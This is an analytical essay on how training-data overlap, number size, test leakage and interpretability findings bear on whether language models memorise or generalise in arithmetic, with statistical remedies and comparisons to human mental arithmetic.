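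Changing the rule reverses the usual effect of overlap. The string "23 + 18 =" may be common in training, but the memorized answer, 41, is now wrong, so familiarity can only hurt. Models did better when they were told the rule than when they had to work it out, and they tended to revert to ordinary arithmetic. These errors don't show that models recall the answers to ordinary sums, because a well-practised method of adding would also give 41.

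### Matching the steps of a multiplication

All these tests use a model's behaviour as evidence of which steps are familiar. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared the steps directly with the training data. They represented a calculation as a graph whose points are digits and intermediate results, with arrows to each result from the values that produced it. The table shows some of the steps in 7 × 49, with invented training problems that contain them.

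| Step | Digits it depends on | Training problem with the same step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 = 63 | 7 and 9 | 7 × 19 |
| 7 × 4 = 28 | 7 and 4 | 7 × 42 |
| 28 + 6 carried = 34 | 7, 4 and 9 | 7 × 149 |

The "full computation" of a step v, written FC(v), is the part of the graph that contains v and everything that leads to it. A step counts as seen if

FC(v) ≅ FC(w)

for some step w in a training problem, where ≅ means that the two parts have the same structure, values and operations. For the result 34, it isn't enough that 28 + 6 occurred somewhere. The 28 must have come from 7 × 4 and the 6 from carrying in 7 × 9. The measure therefore sits between a search for the whole problem and a search for its digit rules, and a researcher can apply it at any depth.

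Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplications with the working written out. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised and failed on larger ones. The full computations in correct test answers had appeared in training significantly more often than those in wrong ones. The researchers concluded that the model might be matching pieces of earlier calculations instead of applying a general method.

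This conclusion is less secure because the comparison uses the steps the model wrote, including the mistaken ones. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 56, no correct training example can contain that step or anything that follows from it, so wrong answers are bound to have fewer matches. A model that applied the general method with occasional random errors would show the same pattern. Counting matches for the correct steps of each problem, whatever the model wrote, would avoid this bias.

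The written steps may also not be the ones that produced the answer. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size not in the training data, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many of these multiplications, with their answers, in pretraining. There are 810,000 possible pairs of that size, so this is plausible only if most of the model's correct answers were to well-known or easy problems. Whatever the source of those answers, a graph of the written working does not fully describe how the model reached them.

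## Why partial overlap is hard to interpret

Models usually do better on problems that share more with their training data. The shared material may have helped, but most of these studies did not randomize which problems overlapped, so the problems with more overlap may simply be easier. The model may also have seen the problems with less overlap in data that nobody searched.

### Common numbers are also easy numbers

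Small numbers are far more common in text than large ones. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a whole number's frequency in natural language is roughly inversely proportional to its size, so 5 should occur about ten times as often as 50. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that round numbers and common dates are also frequent, while long numbers are scarce.

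Small and round numbers are also easier to calculate with. Multiplying 18 by 3 takes fewer steps than multiplying it by 93, and 20 × 18 is 2 × 18 with a zero on the end. If the numbers from 1 to 99 followed the rule exactly, the ten most common would be 1 to 10 and the ten rarest would be 90 to 99. The 77.6-point gap that Razeghi and colleagues found in multiplication would then come from comparing products such as 1 × 18 and 10 × 18 with products such as 97 × 18. Real counts don't follow the rule exactly, but even a model unaffected by frequency would probably show a gap in that comparison.

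FERMAT has the same problem. After fine-tuning, FLAN-large got 24.1% of the two-digit items right, 15.6% of the three-digit and 11.0% of the four-digit. The three sets use the same 1,111 stories and differ only in their numbers.

An item's overlap level also depends largely on the size of its numbers. Each whole number up to 1,000 appeared about 130 times in the fine-tuning questions, so nearly every two-digit item shares a number and an operation with at least one fine-tuning question. Individual numbers from 1,000 to a million appeared far less often. If Sivakumar and Moosavi's generator drew these numbers evenly, only about one in eight four-digit numbers appeared at all, and about 70% of the four-digit items share no number with the fine-tuning questions, which puts them at One Operation, the lowest level.

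FLAN-large's accuracy was 12.4 points lower at One Operation than at Number and Operation, and 13.1 points lower on four-digit items than on two-digit ones. Number size alone could therefore produce much of the overlap trend. But four-digit items may also be harder partly because their numbers are new to the model. The published results can't separate the two effects because they give accuracy by overlap level and by number size, but not by both together.

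Overlap can appear to improve accuracy when the real cause is number length. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gets 90% of two-digit items and 30% of four-digit items right, regardless of overlap. Suppose also that 100 high-overlap items include 80 with two digits and 20 with four, while 100 low-overlap items include 20 with two digits and 80 with four. The model would score 78% on the high-overlap items and 42% on the low-overlap items, a 36-point difference due entirely to number length.

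| | Two-digit items right | Four-digit items right | All items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 of 100 |
| Low overlap | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 |

The totals differ by 36 points although overlap has no effect. Comparing problems of the same size removes the gap, because accuracy in both rows is 90% for two-digit problems and 30% for four-digit problems. To get one overall score per group, a researcher can give both groups the same mixture of sizes. If half the problems have two digits and half have four, both groups score 60%.

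Matching only works if there are items with both high and low overlap at each size. FERMAT has almost no two-digit items with low overlap, but its four-digit items would make a good comparison. A random generator produced both the test numbers and the training numbers, so which four-digit items share a number with training is nearly a matter of chance. By the estimate above, around 300 of the 1,111 do. If FLAN-large scored 12 points higher on those than on the rest, the difference would be easy to detect. Two-number and three-number problems would need to be compared separately, because a third number makes an item both more likely to match and harder to solve.

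Both extra digits and carries can make addition harder for a model. Ivanova and colleagues tested two small models on random additions and fitted a statistical model to the results. For Llama 3 8B, each extra digit in the numbers being added cut the odds of a correct answer by about a third, and each carry cut them by about a fifth. For Phi-3.5-mini, digits mattered but carries had no clear effect. A researcher who matches 23 + 18 with another pair of two-digit numbers should therefore choose a pair that also produces one carry.

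The same check applies to tests that change the numbers in known problems. One GSM-Symbolic template comes from a problem about 62 toys, but it only allows totals between 100 and 500, so it can't generate the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals, and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters as large as the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test. But it comes from a single template, and the estimated difference for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 points.

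Comparing a common number with its neighbours is another way to hold size constant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) did this with a task in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to count the words or characters in a list. The researchers picked every number n up to 100 that was at least twice as common in web text as n − 2, n − 1, n + 1 and n + 2. The average of those four neighbours is n, so the common and rare numbers had the same average size. Both models were much more accurate when the correct count was a common number.

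Guessing might explain that result, though size can't. A model that counts unreliably and often outputs a common number such as 50 will be right more often when the answer is 50, even if it counts no better in those cases. The test also varied the frequency of the answer, whereas Razeghi and colleagues' main comparison varied the frequency of an operand. Their example of 24 and 23 compares neighbouring operands, and the same could be done for every common operand in their data. However, even operands close in size can differ in difficulty. Multiplying by 25 is easier than multiplying by 23 for anyone who knows that four 25s make 100.

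### Training data that nobody searched

FERMAT's five levels cover only the fine-tuning data, and several of the models it tests had already trained on a lot of arithmetic. Bhāskara had trained on 46.89% of the original test problems. The FLAN models had trained on DeepMind Mathematics, a large collection of generated questions. NT5's earlier training included synthetic problems with whole numbers up to 20,000, so a four-digit number that the levels count as unseen may well have appeared in that training.

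Searching only part of the training data can hide a real effect of overlap. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the problems it has seen and 50% of those it hasn't. If half of the problems labeled unseen were in the unsearched data, accuracy on that group would be 65%, and the apparent benefit of overlap would shrink from 30 points to 15. A partial search can also create a false effect. Numbers that are common in the searched data are probably common in the rest, so if a study searches only the fine-tuning data, a benefit of pretraining can look like a benefit of fine-tuning.

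Withholding something from the fine-tuning data doesn't solve this if it was in the pretraining data. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, examined this problem with COGS, a test in which a model translates sentences into logical formulas. The COGS training data uses the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat", and the test uses it as an object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". But T5, the model they tested, was pretrained on a huge collection of web pages, which almost certainly used "hedgehog" as an object many times.

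They therefore replaced the withheld words in two ways and fine-tuned T5 again:

- With made-up words such as "bahufowu", which they had checked were absent from the pretraining text, accuracy fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%.
- With entirely new tokens, for which the model had no learned representation, it fell to between 6% and 32%.

Kim and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. Their control test complicates this conclusion. It put the replaced words in new sentences but kept them in the position used in training. With made-up words, T5 scored 70% to 78% on this control and 74% to 80% on comparable items with the word in a new position. The new position caused no extra difficulty, so the drop seems to come from the unfamiliar words. Pretraining had probably raised the original score more by making "hedgehog" a familiar word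 than by showing it as an object.

The results with new tokens are even harder to interpret. A smaller version of T5 scored 28% with full pretraining and 75% with none. Pretraining evidently made it harder for the model to learn new tokens, so the low scores don't measure only what it had gained from earlier exposure. Similarly, if a pretrained model fails an arithmetic test that uses invented symbols for digits, as Zeng and colleagues' tests did, the failure may reflect trouble with the symbols.

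Controls on only the fine-tuning data can show how a model handles combinations that are new in its fine-tuning task, but not whether the model had seen those combinations before fine-tuning.

Another approach is to use a notation that is rare in text. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 additions in different number bases, with numbers as large as 15-digit decimals. The model learned to add in base 2, base 3 and base 10, and did slightly worse in base 19. Fewer base-19 examples in pretraining could explain the difference, but so could the larger number of digit rules, since addition needs 19 × 19 × 2 = 722 rules in base 19 and 200 in base 10.

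### Leaked problems and random rewards

A model's behaviour can show that a test was in its training data even when the developer hasn't released that data. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can finish MATH-500 questions word for word. Wu and colleagues also found that, given only the first 60% of each question, it answered 53.6% of them correctly, compared with 2.0% on the newer LiveMathBench.

In a strange reinforcement learning result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random instead of depending on whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on such rewards, puts the gain at 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

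Wu and colleagues suspected that random rewards were helping Qwen retrieve leaked answers. To test this, they used their generator, RandomCalculation, to make problems that Qwen could not have seen. Its expressions combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 with their squares, cubes and fractions. They trained the model separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, and kept 300 of each for validation. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

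They also proposed a mechanism. The training method limits how far each update can move a token's probability, in this case to within 20% of its previous value. A token at 50% can move only to between 40% and 60%. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, so nothing stops its probability from rising. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already strongly prefers, which on leaked problems is often the right answer.

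Wu and colleagues say these results rule out the alternative explanation that Qwen improves because it is already strong at mathematics. I think that conclusion is too strong for this comparison.

The two tests differ in more than leakage. MATH-500 has competition problems with short answers and all-or-nothing rewards, while RandomCalculation has long chains of bare arithmetic with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and its rewards depend on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. New competition problems would be a fairer test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. This supports the leakage explanation, although AIME problems are also harder.

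The leak itself is well established, but its role is still disputed. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that a model can be strong at a task without having seen the test, and that studies should distinguish task strength from exposure to the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found similar but weaker signs of leakage in the later Qwen3-8B, and none in Llama and OLMo models. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question, with a preference for code-style reasoning and general model strength as alternatives to leakage. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) concludes that a model can get better at returning a known answer without getting better at solving new problems.

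Fresh problems prevent recall of whole items, but their parts may still be familiar.

### Labels that cover too much

Two thirds of FERMAT's items are at the Number and Operation level, which includes both near copies of training expressions and items that share only one small number and one operation with them. Average accuracy at such a level depends on its mix of items. Suppose a model gets 60% of the near copies right and 20% of the rest. Its accuracy is 22% if near copies make up 5% of the level and 40% if they make up half. Two studies with different mixes could therefore report very different results for the same model at the same level.

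The amount of training data also changes what a label means. Almost any item with small numbers will share a number and an operation with at least one of 200,000 training questions, so a match there is much less informative than a match in a set of 50.

A researcher can avoid this by separately recording how many operands the closest training expression shares, whether the same operation joins them, how many training expressions match equally well, and how common the shared numbers are. Sharing 847 is stronger evidence of a connection than sharing 2. FERMAT's middle level is large enough to divide further. But trying more measures makes it more likely that one will show a trend by chance, so it helps to choose them before looking at the accuracies. Even with finer labels, a researcher can't tell which kind of similarity affects the model's answers.

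### Many versions of one problem

FERMAT's 20,609 items come from only 1,111 problems. If a model misinterprets a story about euros and yen, it will probably fail on most of that story's 19 versions, so they provide much less information than 19 unrelated problems would.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard correction from the social sciences. The standard error measures how much a score would vary if the researcher drew a new set of test items. If s̄ is the average score, sᵢ the score on item i, and n the number of items, the corrected standard error is

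SE(clustered) = √[ SE(independent)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

The sum is over all ordered pairs of different items from the same problem. When a model tends to get both items of a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results within each problem were identical, each problem would count as a single observation.

Miller applied this correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 school problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between a model's results on two versions of the same problem. With the same correlation in FERMAT, the standard error of FLAN-large's overall score would rise from about 0.3 points to 0.7.

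*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the usual clustered confidence intervals fail on small tests and that a Bayesian model of the clusters does better. This matters for FERMAT's Exact level because its 445 items may come from only about a hundred problems.

Comparing two versions of the euro problem at different overlap levels is also useful, because the story and the operation stay the same and the difficulty of the story cancels out. In FERMAT, though, the versions at different levels usually differ in the size of their numbers, so they can still differ in difficulty.

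Regression can deal with both problems at once. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* used this model to compare the original GSM8K problems with their GSM-Symbolic variants:

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = a + bV + cγ + u

p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, γ is the load of numbers in the question, and u adjusts for the difficulty of each template. The coefficient b estimates the effect of being a variant after allowing for the numbers and the template. To measure uncertainty, the researchers refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on a random draw of whole templates so that related questions stayed together. An earlier method had produced two additional significant results, one of them from a model fit that had failed.

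In an overlap study, V would be the item's overlap level. In the invented example with totals of 78% and 42%, a regression that included the number of digits would show no effect of overlap.

Controlling for γ could remove part of a real frequency effect along with the effect of length, because the researchers intended γ to reflect both the length of numbers and their presumed rarity in training. γ also doesn't account for decimals, fractions or carries. If two factors nearly always occur together, a regression can't reliably separate their effects. *Embers of Autoregression* had this problem with a word-swapping task, where probable inputs almost always had probable outputs, so its main regression could not determine which of them mattered.

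### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Matching items by difficulty | items with high and low overlap at each level of difficulty | whether they differ in some way that nobody matched |
| Regression with an effect for each problem | results for every item and good measures of difficulty | which factor matters when overlap and difficulty rise and fall together |
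| Withholding data and retraining | the training data and enough computing power to train again | which part of the withheld text mattered |
| Fresh items | a generator or new authors, and items made after the model's training | whether familiar parts of an item helped |

Matching and regression take little compute, but they can adjust only for measured differences. Retraching the model on altered data changes the overlap directly. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) did this with trivia questions. The researchers sampled questions with different numbers of relevant documents in C4, a large collection of web text, removed all of those documents, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal, and both models did poorly on questions that had few.

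This is good evidence that the documents helped. But the removal took out about 30% of C4, so the new model also lost a lot of other text. This problem would be worse for arithmetic, because documents that contain 23 are very common and most have nothing to do with multiplication.

Removing less training data makes the comparison cleaner but takes more compute. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) points out that testing the effect of a single training example requires a full pretraining run. It compared runs that were identical except for one 194-token passage, inserted at step 200 of 9,536. The effect had decayed by the end of training, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it.

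Testing many items in the same training run, with overlap assigned at random, takes much less computation per item. FERMAT would suit this well, because its training questions come from templates. A researcher could divide the 1,111 problems at random into three groups. The fine-tuning data would include the same calculations in other stories for the first group, the same numbers with different operations for the second, and neither for the third. The groups should be about equally difficult and equally familiar from pretraining, so a difference in accuracy would come from the added questions. This would also test Sivakumar and Moosavi's claim that familiar numbers help even without the matching operation. The researcher would have to remove accidental matches between groups, and the result would apply only to fine-tuning. Doing the same for pretraining would mean adding the questions to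 the pretraining text and training the model from the beginning.

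## What overlap can show about generalisation and memorisation

Even a study that matched its problems for difficulty and searched every stage of training would show only how much of each problem the model had seen. How the model solved the problem would still have to be inferred, and the same figures can support opposite conclusions. In Dalton's results for Olmo 3, overlap and accuracy both fell as the sums got longer. One reader could conclude that the model has learned to add, because most of its finished answers to six-digit sums were right and it had almost certainly never seen those sums. Another could conclude that the model is remembering, because it did best where overlap was highest.

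The argument for generalisation runs as follows:

1. The item was absent from training.
2. The model answers it reliably.
3. Only recall or generalisation could explain this.
4. So the model generalises.

The argument for memorisation is shorter:

1. The model's accuracy rises with overlap.
2. A true reasoner's accuracy would not.
3. So the model memorises.

Each argument depends on a premise that searching the training data cannot test. The premise of one is that recall and generalisation are the only options, and the premise of the other is that a true reasoner does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

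### Between recall and generalisation

If an item was absent from training and the model answers it reliably, the model didn't recall the whole item. For six-digit sums, a counting argument is enough to establish that absence. But the model may have recalled smaller pieces. A model that has stored the 200 rules for adding a column of digits, and applies them from right to left, can add numbers of any length. Most people would say that such a model knows how to add, even though it recalls every rule it uses.

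In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3, answer bare problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts of the network matter, they ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded the activity of one part. They then put that activity into the run on 226 − 68 and measured how far the model's prediction moved from 158 towards 38. In the smaller Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce the correct answers.

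Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. Another kind responds when the first operand is even. No single rule identifies the answer, but several together can. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, a second favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of the 31 numbers in the range, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of those only 158 leaves a remainder of 2.

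To check that these neurons cause the correct answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on problems it doesn't cover. Other rules presumably compensated in part. Switching off the neurons for several of the rules that fit a problem reduced accuracy much more.

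Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics". This contradicts the premise that only recall or generalisation could explain success on an unseen item. About 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000 have a result between 150 and 180, so a rule learned from some of them will help with thousands that the model was not trained on. If generalisation only means answering unseen items correctly, these models generalise. But such rules may not work on larger numbers, so it would be misleading to say that the models have learned to subtract.

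An overlap count would not have shown this. Practice on 300 − 140 = 160 could strengthen the rule for results between 150 and 180, but it shares neither operand with 226 − 68 = 158, so the test item would be at the lowest level of Sivakumar and Moosavi's scale.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into categories they had noticed by eye, and another team might have found a more orderly method in the same activity. Their models also read numbers such as 226 as single tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

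### Rival accounts of how models add

Later work disputes whether models use only these rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models represent each number as a point on a helix, a spiral that repeats at regular intervals, and combine the points for two operands into the point for their sum. This works like adding hours on a clock. On a dial with ten positions, 23 points to 3 and 18 points to 8, and adding the two turns brings the hand to 1, the last digit of 41. Other dials would supply the rest of the number.

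At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum fitted the model's internal state better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Interventions also showed that this helix affects the answer. This is good evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence about how it computes the sum. A collection of partial rules might build the same helix, and a neuron that favours results ending in 1 might simply be reading the helix. The helix and the partial rules could describe the same neurons at different levels of detail.

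*Modular Arithmetic* gives another account, in which separate groups of neurons handle ones, tens and hundreds, and says that researchers still lack a unified understanding of how language models do basic arithmetic. Models may not use a single method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests which of several explanations best predicts how models judge which of two measurements is larger. The results best fit simple rules about the numbers and units, but the paper says that its methods can't rule out exact calculation, and that both might exist in the same model.

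Carries are the hardest test for any of these accounts. Dalton trained probes to read the carries in a sum from Olmo 3's internal activity, and they did about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, so the information is there at both stages. To test whether the model uses it, Dalton paired up sums in which reversing one incoming carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, then altered the activity that seemed to represent that carry. On 64 test pairs, one method produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the final model and 1.6% of the time in the version that had only been fine-tuned. Replacing a stretch of activity outright never produced it.

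The model may store the carry in a more scattered form than the methods assumed, or the changes may have been in the wrong place. Either way, nobody has yet shown by such an experiment that a large language model adds as we do on paper, with a carry that changes only the next column. Dalton points out that most earlier studies avoided carries.

Studies of a model's internals can also test whether it processes two problems in the same way. A symbolic problem and a word problem with the same numbers and operation count as Exact on the five-level scale, however the model processes them. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identifies the neurons that matter most for each of symbolic arithmetic, word problems and code, then looks for those common to all three. If the model had learned each format separately, the formats would share few of these neurons, and training on one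 format would be a poor predictor of success on another.

### Copying the last number

Changing the numbers in a known problem is a common way to rule out memorisation. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Ming Liu (2026) used this method to study what small models do after they have written out their working, and found that they neither recall nor calculate the answer.

Liu took GSM8K word problems that a model had solved, edited the numbers in its written solution, and had it give only the final answer from there. The table shows how often that answer was right. The rows use slightly different subsets of the problems, and Gemma scored low even with an unedited solution because it handled the test format poorly.

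| Working given to the model | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong steps, right answer at the end | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right steps, wrong answer at the end | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |

Wrong steps did almost no harm as long as the right answer came at the end. A wrong answer at the end did severe harm, even after correct steps, because the models usually copied it. They did better with no final number, so they could sometimes finish the calculation but didn't when there was a number to copy. Copying also depended on the wording around the number. Qwen copied a wrong number 77% of the time when the text said the answer "should be" that number, and 21% of the time when the number appeared in a passing note.

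Liu used GSM-Symbolic, which has new numbers, to test whether the models took this shortcut only because they had memorised GSM8K. One sign of the shortcut is that shuffling the steps of a solution does little harm. On the new problems, Qwen kept 73% of the benefit of its working after a shuffle and Llama kept 81%, close to the 68% and 83% on GSM8K. Recall of the original problems therefore can't explain the pattern. This check used only 74 and 86 problems, and it repeated the shuffling but not the swapped answers. Liu also repeated the main copying experiment on SVAMP, another set of word problems, with similar results.

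The argument for generalisation fails for the second row of the table. With new numbers, the item is absent from training and the model answers it almost perfectly, but at this stage it only copies. The copying is less of a concern in ordinary use, where a model that writes its own working usually ends with the result and then copies it from the last line, as a person would. Any calculation would have happened earlier, and Ming Liu makes no claim about that stage.

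Larger models also copied wrong final numbers much less often. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter version did so 9.5% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama did so between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on the number. But a model that rarely copies wrong numbers may still copy right ones, which complicates one of Dalton's results. When Dalton gave each version of Olmo 3 working written by the others, all of them did best with the working from the final version. That working may have more useful steps, or it may just end with the right number more often.

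### Skilled people also do better on familiar problems

Overlap affects how people do arithmetic, whereas the argument for memorisation rests on the assumption that it would not affect a true reasoner. Adults are slower and make more mistakes on 9 × 8 than on 2 × 3, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* found slower responses to larger operands even when people only had to estimate.

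Psychologists disagree about the cause, and their dispute closely resembles the one over language models. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* (Prado, Lu and colleagues, 2013) describes two main explanations. The first is that schools give less practice on large products, so the answers are harder to retrieve from memory and easier to confuse with neighbours in the table, such as 56 for 8 × 6. The second is that people more often calculate large products, for example by turning 8 × 9 into 8 × 10 − 8, and calculation is slower and less accurate than recall.

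The right explanation may depend on schooling. Adults educated in China report that they recall nearly all single-digit products, while those educated in North America report a mixture of recall and calculation. Self-reports are unreliable, so Prado and colleagues scanned the brains of 27 Chinese and 26 American adults while they judged whether products were correct. Larger problems raised activity more in the Chinese group in regions that process the sounds of words, and more in the American group in a region associated with handling quantities. This is consistent with the Chinese group recalling answers and the American group calculating them, although brain activity is only indirect evidence of what someone is doing.

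Both groups show the problem-size effect, so we can't use it to tell whether a person recalls or calculates. Earlier studies that Prado and colleagues cite also found that the effect was smaller in Chinese adults, who seem to rely more on recall. This counts against Razeghi and colleagues' suggestion that a performance gap of zero may be necessary for a claim of reasoning. A model that had stored every two-digit product perfectly would have no gap.

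Improvement with practice also doesn't imply that someone has switched to recall. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* describes a classic experiment in which first graders' time to add two digits rose by about 410 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number, as if they were counting up from the larger one. In adults the figure was about 20 milliseconds, which seemed too fast for counting, so the experimenters concluded that adults recall the answers. But practice might also speed up counting until it feels like recall. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* examines this possibility in children. Psychologists still disagree about how adults do small additions after decades of experiments, and *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) defends the fast-counting view against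 critics who prefer recall.

The comparison with people is limited. In these experiments, people have also practised the larger problems less, just as larger numbers are rarer in a model's training text, so the problem-size effect does not clearly show that practice is the cause. People's performance also differs mostly in speed, whereas GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher with 24 as an operand than with 23. It would be strange for an adult who knew long multiplication to have that much trouble with 23.

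A more careful premise is that a reliable general method does not produce large differences in accuracy between equally hard problems. This is plausible, and GPT-J's results fit badly with such a method. But this premise supports a different conclusion, that the model lacks a reliable general method. It might lack one because it recalls products, because it has partial rules that work better for some numbers, or because it represents some numbers poorly. Accuracy that rises with overlap doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

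### Which documents influenced the answer

An overlap count finds matching text but doesn't show whether the match affected the model's answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that effect for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They compared factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations.

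Removing each of millions of documents in turn and retraining the model would cost far too much, so the researchers estimated the effect on the answer with an influence function:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's internal settings, f is the log-probability of its answer, and L is its error in predicting document x. The symbol ∇ gives the change in settings that raises a quantity fastest, and H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current settings. Roughly, a document scores high if learning from it also makes the answer more probable.

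The researchers scored five million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for each of 80 questions per model, then looked for the answers in the 500 highest-scoring documents.

| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

In a partial search of the sample, the researchers found the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. An overlap search would have counted those documents as matches, though by this measure they had little effect on the answer.

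The high-scoring documents tended to show a method. A formula or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no influential documents in common. Some of this shared influence came from the layout of the steps, but most control questions that looked alike and needed no reasoning didn't show it.

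The main objection, which Ruis and colleagues raise themselves, is that they examined only a sample of the pretraining data. The models might depend on rare documents that the sample missed, and the answers might be influential after all. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and that seems right.

A stronger objection is that a model could memorise a common fact without any one document having much influence. An equation such as 3 × 7 = 21 must occur in a huge number of documents, so the model would have learned it from the others if one were missing. Low influence is therefore better evidence against recall of a rare equation than of a common one. It is also evidence mainly about pretraining, because the researchers left out fine-tuning data. Their estimates covered only some of the network's parameters, although retraining without the high-scoring documents in a fine-tuning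 set lowered accuracy more than retraining without randomly chosen ones.

Researchers can also test the role of methods by choosing the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) pretrained models on sequences generated by simple explicit algorithms and found that particular kinds of sequence improved particular reasoning skills. This supports the idea that models can transfer a procedure between tasks. If so, the overlap that matters most for arithmetic may be with pages that explain how to multiply, which a search for 23 and 18 would not find.

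### Problems that nobody had solved

The surest way to exclude recall is to use a problem whose answer did not exist when the model was trained. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean, according to Shurui Liu (2026) in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Nobody had a proof before then, so no training text can have contained one.

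The label "open" is less reliable for obscure problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and an online list records which remain unsolved. Some of those that AI systems solved turned out to have been solved already. Shurui Liu notes that Erdős problem 397 had appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found a remark in a 1981 paper that had settled problem 1089 without anyone noticing. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten more problems for which GPT-5 found published solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in one study of 700 conjectures labelled open, a system addressed 13, and eight of those already had solutions in the literature. A model trained on those papers might have produced the solutions from memory, and experts who didn't know of the papers would have taken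 them for discoveries.

The method may be familiar even when recall of the answer is impossible. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 problems, and the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a technique of his own in two of them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes it as replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, and says that the two problems "could not be farther apart". He also calls the solutions "deeply creative", and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. A solution can reuse a known technique and still be creative, because seeing that an old technique fits a new problem is often the creative part. Sauer remarks that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse.

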